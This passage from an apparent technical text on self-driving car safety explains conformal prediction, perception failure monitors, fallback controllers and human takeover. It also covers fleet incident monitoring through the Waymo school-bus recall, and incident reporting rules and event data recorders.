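*Conformal prediction* converts any score, however poor, into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the detector estimates the distance to each pedestrian, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which in this case has four steps:

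1. Collect n examples that played no part in training and measure the true distances. Here n is 999.
2. Calculate the size of the detector's error for each example.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted failure rate. With α = 0.1 this is the 900th smallest error. Suppose it is 1.8 metres.
4. For each new pedestrian, report the detector's estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres.

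If no two errors are exactly equal, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ probability that the range contains the true distance ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

If the new pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the other 999, her error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when all the errors are sorted together. In 900 of those positions, it is no larger than 1.8 metres. This proof works for any network, as long as the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

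The same method works for labels. The car might receive the set "pedestrian or cyclist" instead of a single label, and a large set is a reason to drive more carefully. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the set is useful, because the procedure would meet it even with scores that were random noise, by returning a large random selection of labels.

Conformal prediction still requires long tests to collect enough data when the target failure rate is very low. The position in step 3 cannot be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For a failure rate of one in a million, engineers need 999,999 examples, and with fewer they would have to report an infinite range. The true coverage also varies from one calibration set to another. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

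*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the truth. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some conformal methods calculate it only for objects the detector found, so a missed pedestrian does not count as a failure. A variant called *conformal risk control* can limit the share of missed objects instead. Engineers lower the score threshold for accepting a box until the average share missed in the calibration images is slightly below the limit. For a limit of 10% and 1,000 images, they aim for 9.91%. The lower threshold also lets through more empty boxes.

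### Why the guarantee is only an average

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right for enough of the older patients. Similarly, a taxi's distance ranges could contain the true distance in 94% of ordinary encounters but only 14% of encounters on rainy nights. If rainy nights account for 5% of encounters, the overall rate is still 90%.

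*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test in which a tenth of the images were corrupted. All the methods reached 90% coverage on average, but the standard one fell below that on the images where the classifier was least reliable.

Engineers would prefer a guarantee for each situation. Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues restate, proved that no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration data practically never contain the exact input the system is now handling. The true value could follow a different pattern at that input, and no amount of data from other inputs can rule this out. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every input and every possible distribution would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input.

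A weaker guarantee is 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A doctor can achieve this by using ranges that fail only 0.5% of the time overall, because even if all the failures occurred in a single tenth of the patients, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range. These ranges are very wide, though, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better for all possible groups at once.

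The practical compromise is to name groups in advance, such as dry days, rainy days, dry nights and rainy nights, and calibrate each one separately. This works if each group has enough examples, but it does not protect a group that nobody named.

Distribution shift removes even the average guarantee, because the calibration examples and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on recorded traffic with a crude predictor that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity. Researchers calibrated circles around the predicted positions to contain the true position 90% of the time, but coverage fell to 66.9% when they calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns. Moving from Boston to Singapore made little difference, since 90% of predictions were within about 24 metres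 of the true position in both cities. A circle of that radius covers several lanes and both pavements, so the guarantee was of little use to a driver even where it held.

A shift can also make the sets larger than necessary. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated on traffic slower than 5 metres per second and tested on faster traffic, where coverage rose from about 90% to 99.8%. Fast vehicles follow straighter paths and are easier to predict. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic would probably have lowered coverage.

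If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new mix. This restored coverage on turns to 90.5%. It only works when the relationship between input and truth has stayed the same, so it would not help if pedestrians began to behave differently. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that coverage drops only slightly when conditions change slowly. After a sudden change, the loss becomes small once plenty of new data have arrived, which is too late for the first cars that meet the change.

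### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures the distance between the training data and either the image or the numbers inside the network as it processes the image. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The unlearnability theorems show that no such detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input. Even an out-of-distribution detector that was perfect for a company's streets would miss some of the pedestrian detector's errors.

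Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguished detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting wrong outputs. A network may miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car at dusk, even though the sight is familiar. It may also correctly identify a person in a mascot costume it has never seen before. They measured the difference using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. They knew which images came from the unfamiliar sets, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. For images of new kinds of object, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on images that were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately manipulated.

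Even a monitor that detects every unfamiliar input perfectly will reject some correct answers. In the same work, one level of added brightness lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Rejecting every image brightened to that level would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. The figure of 7% depends on the mix of images in the tests. On ordinary streets, where most inputs are familiar, a larger share of errors may come from familiar scenes.

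### False alarms

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector so that it raises an alarm on at most a chosen share of familiar inputs. If engineers choose 0.1%, a car that makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, can still have 36 false alarms an hour on ordinary streets.

Real hazards are much rarer. In the taxi's safety case, the detector dangerously misses a person about once in 100,000 miles, which is 5,000 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. In that time the monitor raises 180,000 false alarms. If the miss lasts one second and the monitor catches it in all ten decisions, only about one alarm in 18,000 is real. In general,

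share of alarms that are real = h·s / [h·s + (1 − h)·f]

where h is the share of decisions with a hazard, s is the share of those hazards that the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When h is tiny, f dominates. For half of the alarms to be real, the taxi's monitor could raise only one false alarm in 18 million decisions.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only once in about 28,000 hours. But successive images are not independent for either the monitor or the detector, so the real improvement is much smaller. Waiting for the third image also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 2.7 metres.

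The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Passengers may hardly notice if a self-driving taxi slows slightly 36 times an hour, but 36 emergency stops an hour would be dangerous for anyone behind it. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for braking hard.

### Recent tests of perception monitors

Yatbaz and colleagues built their monitor for a lidar detector. The monitor takes simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, from the detector's inner layers over four successive frames, and returns the probability that the detector is missing a road user in the current frame. They used 850 recorded drives of 20 seconds each, labelled twice a second. A frame counted as having a miss if any road user within 50 metres in the corridor ahead had no matching box within 3 metres. The test set had 6,019 frames, 918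 of them with a miss.

The best version scored 0.704 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure is the probability that a random frame with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a random frame without one. A version that used a single frame scored 0.686. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and the number of misses.

| Misses caught | False alarms among good frames | Share of alarms that were real |
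|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

Misses occurred in 15% of all frames. When the monitor was set to catch 95% of them, an alarm raised the probability of a miss only to 18%. The absence of an alarm was more informative, lowering the probability to about 4%. If only one frame in 1,000 contained a miss, about one in 800 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. To catch 99% of misses, every version had to raise an alarm on more than 90% of the frames without a miss. The researchers therefore present the monitor as a computationally light extra signal for a larger system, not as a safety mechanism on its own. They tested one detector on one dataset, so other combinations may do better or worse.

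In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) had more success with photographs of people. Their monitor compares a person detector's internal representation of an image with that of a large general-purpose image network. They trained the monitor on images labelled by whether the detector had found everyone, then set it to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had succeeded. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all 2,693 test photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted.

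The improvement nearly vanished on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, where the detector found 29.1% of people overall and 34.2% in the accepted images. In the bad-weather images, which are closest to driving, it found 66.1% overall and 71.4% in the accepted images. Three out-of-distribution methods in the same comparison performed close to chance on the ordinary photographs, as Guérin's distinction would suggest, though they were not given examples of failures.

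In a test on photographs, difficult images that the monitor rejects are left out of the results, but a car still has to handle the street ahead after its monitor rejects an image. The monitor's value therefore depends on whether the car has something safer to do.

### Physical checks and a second sensor

A program can catch some errors without another trained network by checking each detection against physical limits and rejecting the impossible ones. For example, a person cannot be four metres tall or move 20 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart. Serban gives the example of a drone whose camera detects a bird at an altitude where there are none, an error that an ordinary altimeter can reveal. Such checks can also flag a pedestrian who vanishes from an open pavement between two images, but they miss anyone the detector never found and any error that is physically possible.

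A second sensor can detect people whom the first one missed. Comparing the two sensors' lists of objects shows where they differ. This check fails when rain affects both sensors, and when they disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing which report to use. Braking for anything either sensor reports is cautious, but it means braking for false alarms from both. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that compares different perception models and has a separate monitor for unfamiliar scenes. The system's first evaluation was only qualitative, so it gives no error rates.

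The car also has to detect when it has left its operational design domain. The National Academies describe a motorway system that might use satellite positioning to check that the car is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog. Positioning is fairly dependable, but recognising fog usually requires another learned component, which makes its own mistakes.

### A simple controller that can override a complex one

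Serban proposes letting a learned planner suggest manoeuvres while a separate executor restrains unsafe ones. His paper contains no results. The idea is older than deep learning, and Lui Sha developed it in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, is ready to take over. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

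The decision logic takes the state of the system and the complex controller's command. It allows the command only if the simple controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. For a car approaching an obstacle, the space it needs is roughly

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time until the brakes act, and a is its deceleration. At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, with 0.1 seconds until the next check, 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 19 metres. While there is more clear road than that, the planner may do as it likes. At 19 metres the simple controller brakes, whatever the planner commands.

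Engineers can prove that this rule prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle, but only if the car brakes as hard as they assumed and has measured the clear distance correctly. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need 34 metres. If engineers always assume a wet road, the override will interrupt many safe manoeuvres on dry ones. Simplex protects well against bad decisions but much less well against bad perception. It can easily override a planner that commands full speed towards a visible wall, but it can't account for a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

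### Stopping, slowing down or asking for help

For many machines, stopping is the simplest fallback. An industrial robot can cut its power when someone enters its cell, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely do the same. A car can stop, but a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, and one at a junction may block an ambulance. To stop safely, the car therefore has to find a suitable place, using the same perception that may have just failed.

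Degraded operation keeps the system working with more caution. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, turn up its headlights at night, and leave a very large margin around anything that might move. Slowing from 30 to 20 miles an hour cuts its braking distance from 19 metres to about 9. This caution gives the sensors more time and limits the harm from a false alarm, but it helps only if the alarm comes early enough.

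In medicine the usual fallback is a person. A network that reads eye photographs can refer the doubtful ones to a doctor, who has time to look, but a driver taking over from an automated car may have only seconds. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation, and longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something else. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 85 metres in 2.7 seconds.

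The average takeover time is a poor basis for design, because the car also has to be safe with drivers who take longer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-emergency conditions. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse. Much of this evidence comes from simulators, where people know they are being tested and that no one can get hurt.

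The UN's motorway lane-keeping regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took longer than that to take over, so a car that hands control to a person still needs a fallback that works without the driver.

At Level 2 there may be no request to take over, since the driver is supposed to notice the problem. People are bad at this. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they began to miss noticeably more of them. Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not fully solve the problem. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track until it failed to respond to an obstacle. Twenty-one hit the obstacle while looking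 at it, apparently because they expected the car to act. Cameras that watch the driver can detect someone looking away but not this misplaced trust, and driver monitoring did not prevent fatal crashes in Ford cars with hands-free steering.

A driverless taxi can request help from a remote person instead. Waymo's remote staff answer questions or suggest a path, but the car still drives itself. This works when a taxi is waiting behind a parked lorry and its software can't determine whether to pass. It is too slow when a child runs into the road, because the staff member needs time to understand the scene. The connection may also fail, or the staff member may be wrong, as one in Austin was.

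Remote help also depends on the cars not all needing it at once. If 1,000 taxis each send one request every ten hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one assistant could just about keep up. If something unusual makes every taxi send a request every five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for confirmation. The company said that the surge of requests caused a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

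## Monitoring a deployed fleet and reporting incidents

Once a system is in use, its operator can compare how it behaves with the predictions in its safety case. This is called *in-service monitoring*. The operator chooses measurements, collects events, investigates the worrying ones, changes the system, and checks whether the change worked. Waymo followed these steps after its cars began driving past stopped school buses in 2025, but the problem continued after its fix.

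### Indicators and thresholds

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold that tests one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and someone has to investigate. The taxi company from the earlier safety case could use these indicators:

| Assumption in the safety case | What the company could measure |
|---|---|
| Someone enters a taxi's path about once every 100 miles | Such encounters per 100 miles, by district and time of day |
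| The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | Share of people missed, from recordings checked afterwards |
| The lidar monitor fails in at most 1 in 200 of those misses | Share of the detector's misses in which the monitor also failed |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | Share of wrong answers in a sample that a second person checks |

The first indicator measures the surroundings instead of the taxi. If a new stadium doubles the number of people stepping into the road, collisions will roughly double even though every component works as well as before.

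Most of the events behind these indicators are *near misses*, which could have hurt someone but didn't. They are much more common than injuries and so give earlier warning, but they are harder to find. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the taxi drives on and its log shows no pedestrian. The company can find the event only through an independent source, such as slower, more accurate software that re-examines the recordings, or somebody else's camera.

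An alarm threshold has to separate real changes from chance. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, and its safety case allows one illegal pass in 10,000. The company should expect about one pass every two weeks. A threshold of two passes in a week would give a false alarm about once in 11 weeks, and a threshold of three about once in 70 weeks. If a bad update makes passes ten times as common, the company still has an 88% chance of noticing within a week with the threshold of three. A pass close to a child deserves an investigation whatever the weekly count.

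### From the first school-bus event to the recall

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a media report prompted the inquiry, and the incident it described was the only one on file. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

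Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file. Its cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes wrongly triggered those features while a car was waiting for a school bus. The car calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

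| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's field monitoring finds |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in passes and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
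| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

A recall is the formal American procedure for correcting a safety defect. In this case, Waymo had finished the update more than three weeks before it filed the recall, and no car had to go back to a workshop.

By this account, the company's monitoring worked and the correction took eight weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven had a different cause or had not yet been linked to the defect.

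Some violations may also predate the August release. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, but she does not date each one. The timing matters for judging Waymo's monitoring. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was old, Waymo either did not know about it or did not act on it until the public complained. If it was new, Waymo's pre-release checks missed it, and millions of safe miles with earlier software were a poor guide to the new version. Waymo's explanation implies the behaviour was new.

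### What the fix missed

On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said in a statement that Waymo refused to suspend service (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

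In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Such a short test could easily miss a rare failure. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought Austin's total to 24.

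The event of 12 January is the best documented, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating it. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), published in March, gives the initial facts. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

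The November fix would probably not have prevented this. It made waiting for an active school bus more important than clearing the road, which helps only if the software treats the bus as active. Here the car waited correctly until an assistant gave it a wrong answer. Because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" would only cause a short delay, Waymo could have required a second person to confirm a "no", or kept the car stationary while any camera still showed an extended stop arm. A company that monitored only its software's behavior, and not how often its assistants were wrong, would have had no indicator for this failure.

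These facts are preliminary, and they do not explain why the assistant answered "No". The reason could be a poor or delayed image, a confusing prompt or carelessness, and each would need a different remedy. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so a final report is unlikely before 2027.

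### Checking whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have had some effect.

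Suppose there were 20 violations in the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the update, and 30 in the next 40 weeks of school. Then 60% of the violations came after the update, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.75. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total count as confidential.

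Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, that is an improvement on 24 citations in about five months. However, the period includes the summer holidays, and a city without cameras on its buses will issue few citations even if the cars pass buses illegally. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses for each software version, with the passes counted by an independent source.

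### Restricting the fleet in the meantime

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo made the restrictions through weather controls and map changes, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed in May. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for four years before the flood revealed it.

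In effect, the company narrowed the operational design domain while it worked on the software. It could have done the same near school buses, but that would have restricted service more, because the Austin district named more than eight hours of every school day. Waymo also said it was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. If that is true, a suspension that moved passengers into human-driven cars might have made children slightly less safe. Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses. He also asks what criteria a company should use to stand down its cars when it has proof that they are breaking the law. It would help to set those criteria before the first violation, when the company has less to lose by making them strict.

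### Who has to report what

NHTSA's main source of reports on automated vehicles is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. Most other reporting requirements apply to different products or cover more events without a crash.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Certain crashes with an ADS or Level 2 system on at any time from 30 seconds before impact | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ADS crashes | NHTSA | Most of each report, in files updated monthly |
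| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety-relevant occurrences in service | Early notice of serious occurrences, then periodic reports | The approval authority, or whichever body national law names | No general public database |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No duty to publish individual reports |
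| US medical-device reporting | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | A searchable database, with redactions |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a crash as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

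The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it did not require reports of the school-bus passes. When a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency can investigate events without a crash, but it has to learn of them first, and it learned of the school-bus passes from a news report.

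Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted companies to report near misses as well. NHTSA declined because of the extra work (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). That objection makes sense for near misses in general, which are hard to define and could number in the thousands, but it is weaker for traffic citations, which companies already receive in writing. NHTSA kept the order unchanged for now but plans to make it a permanent regulation.

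The UN instruments take a broader approach and make monitoring part of the manufacturer's safety management. Earlier UN guidelines included occurrences short of a crash, such as a vehicle operating outside its design domain. A pattern of illegal passes would fit more naturally into such reports. How much authorities learn will depend on how they interpret the rules, and they still have no agreed guidance on this.

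The *EU AI Act* (2024), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a written plan (Article 72). They must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (Article 73). Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice their duties begin on the same dates.

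Even then, the two articles will not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Article 2 leaves those to their own approval laws. When the EU updates those laws, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account, but not its rules on monitoring and incident reports. Article 73 would therefore not cover a robotaxi in Paris, though it could cover a learned system that manages the city's traffic signals. Makers of medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because device law already requires them to report deaths and injuries.

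Aviation does the most to collect reports of near misses. European law gives pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff 72 hours to report occurrences that could have endangered an aircraft. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential, voluntary reporting system since 1976, and regulators often waive penalties for unintentional violations that people report. These systems depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. An empty driverless taxi has nobody aboard to notice, so the operator has to find the events in its recordings.

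### How incident counts mislead

Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses when Waymo's total reached 24, or about one in 290. Waymo's cars do better than the average driver only if they account for more than one in 290 of all encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. Koopman's rough calculation makes them perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo claims they are better. On the Austin figures, Koopman would be right if Waymo's cars accounted for about one in 2,900 encounters. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, but that is too vague to show their share in Austin.

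An assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who received a citation did not get a second one. A fine usually seems to change a driver's behaviour, whereas Waymo's cars kept making the same kind of mistake until engineers found each cause. Comparing the rates directly would be unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one person does.

Detection also varies by city. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses. Software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff screen them, and the police decide which ones deserve a citation. In Atlanta, according to Koopman, reports depend on people seeing the violations. Atlanta's smaller total therefore does not show that Waymo's cars drove better there.

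Crash reports under the Standing General Order have the same weaknesses. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send it detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year, but one learns of 95 and the other learns of 20, the first will look almost five times as dangerous.

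The order requires a company to report a crash only when it has *notice* of it. Notice is defined broadly and includes rumours, lawsuits and news stories, but companies do not have to look for crashes themselves. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls this a significant weakness, citing Ford, which learned of one fatal crash from social media two weeks later. It proposes that any company able to receive data from its vehicles be required to identify crashes in that data. This would remove much of the advantage of not knowing about crashes, but it might also discourage some manufacturers from building vehicles that can send data.

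Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report an ADS crash that causes under $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit theirs and nothing more serious happened. A fall in the number of reports after that date could come entirely from the new threshold rather than from better safety.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Outside researchers would need these parts most to connect a crash to a particular update. Without the version, nobody outside the company and the agency could see that crashes began to rise after a release like the one in August 2025.

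Even a complete report may contain little information about the algorithm. The order's form records whether the system was on, how the vehicle was moving and what it hit, but has no field for what the software detected or predicted. The school-bus recall is unusually informative because Waymo traced the behaviour to a change in prediction. The flooded-road recall describes a car that detected the water and kept driving, but does not explain why.

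Medical reports have a similar gap. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined American reports on 823 devices with learned components that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports, nearly all about a handful of products. Failures of the other devices may go unreported, because the reporting system was built for events such as a broken part or an injured patient. Babic and colleagues point out that it has no good way to record a gradual loss of accuracy caused by distribution shift. If a network and a doctor both miss a tumour on a scan, the cancer may not be discovered for a year. By then the hospital may treat the miss as the doctor's error, and nobody files a report about the device.

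## Deciding what to record

After a crash, investigators can use only the data that the vehicle's designers chose to store. NHTSA's crash form has no field for what the software detected, and many cars do not store it. Designers can choose better if they start with the questions people ask after a crash and work out which data would answer them.

### From questions to data

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a man who is pushing a bicycle across a street at dusk.

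| Question | Data that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who was in control? | Times at which the automation switched on or off, with the cause of each change |
| What did the sensors pick up? | Camera images, lidar and radar returns, signs of a dirty or blocked sensor |
| How did the software interpret this? | Each detected object's label, position, speed and score |
| What did it predict and plan? | The man's predicted path and the taxi's intended path |
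| What did it command? | Requests to brake or steer, and the vehicle's response |
| What did people see, hear and do? | Warnings, messages to and from remote staff, gaze, hands and pedals |
| Which version was running? | Versions of the software, network and map, and all settings |

Investigators need several of these answers to locate the cause. If the taxi never requested braking, the list of objects shows whether the detector had found the man. If it had not, the images show whether he was in plain view or hidden behind a van. Investigators could not tell from the images alone whether the detector missed him or the planner failed to respond to him, and the two faults need different repairs.

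The list should include boxes that the software discarded. If the network gave the man a score of 0.45 and the threshold was 0.5, a lower threshold might have saved him. If the network returned no box for him, changing the threshold would not have helped. These two cases look the same if the recorder stores only the accepted boxes.

The taxi can store a *hash* of its network, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, instead of a full copy, as long as the manufacturer keeps every version it has released. Engineers can then rerun the decision later with the right version and the exact sensor data.

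### Recorders for cars and robots

The *event data recorder*, or EDR, developed from the airbag controller. It measures acceleration continuously and saves a few seconds of data when the car's speed changes abruptly. American law does not require one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of cars from model year 2021 have the capability, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). If a car has an EDR, federal rules specify what it must store, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. The rules originally required data from the 5 seconds before the crash at two samples a second, and a 2024 amendment extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. Neither version covers driving automation. European rules also require the state of systems such as emergency braking and automatic steering.

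An EDR can also fail to record a collision with a pedestrian. In the United States, the trigger for recording is a change in speed of 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80-kilogram person at 50 kilometres an hour loses only about 2 kilometres an hour from the impact itself, so the EDR may save nothing.

The *data storage system for automated driving*, or DSSAD, mainly records who was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, the motorway lane-keeping regulation, introduced it as a log of time-stamped events, such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over, or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. The log should hold about 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use, before it overwrites the oldest. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, the British transport research company TRL explains that if the log confirms that the automation was driving,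 the company responsible for the vehicle would be liable in Great Britain instead of the person on board.

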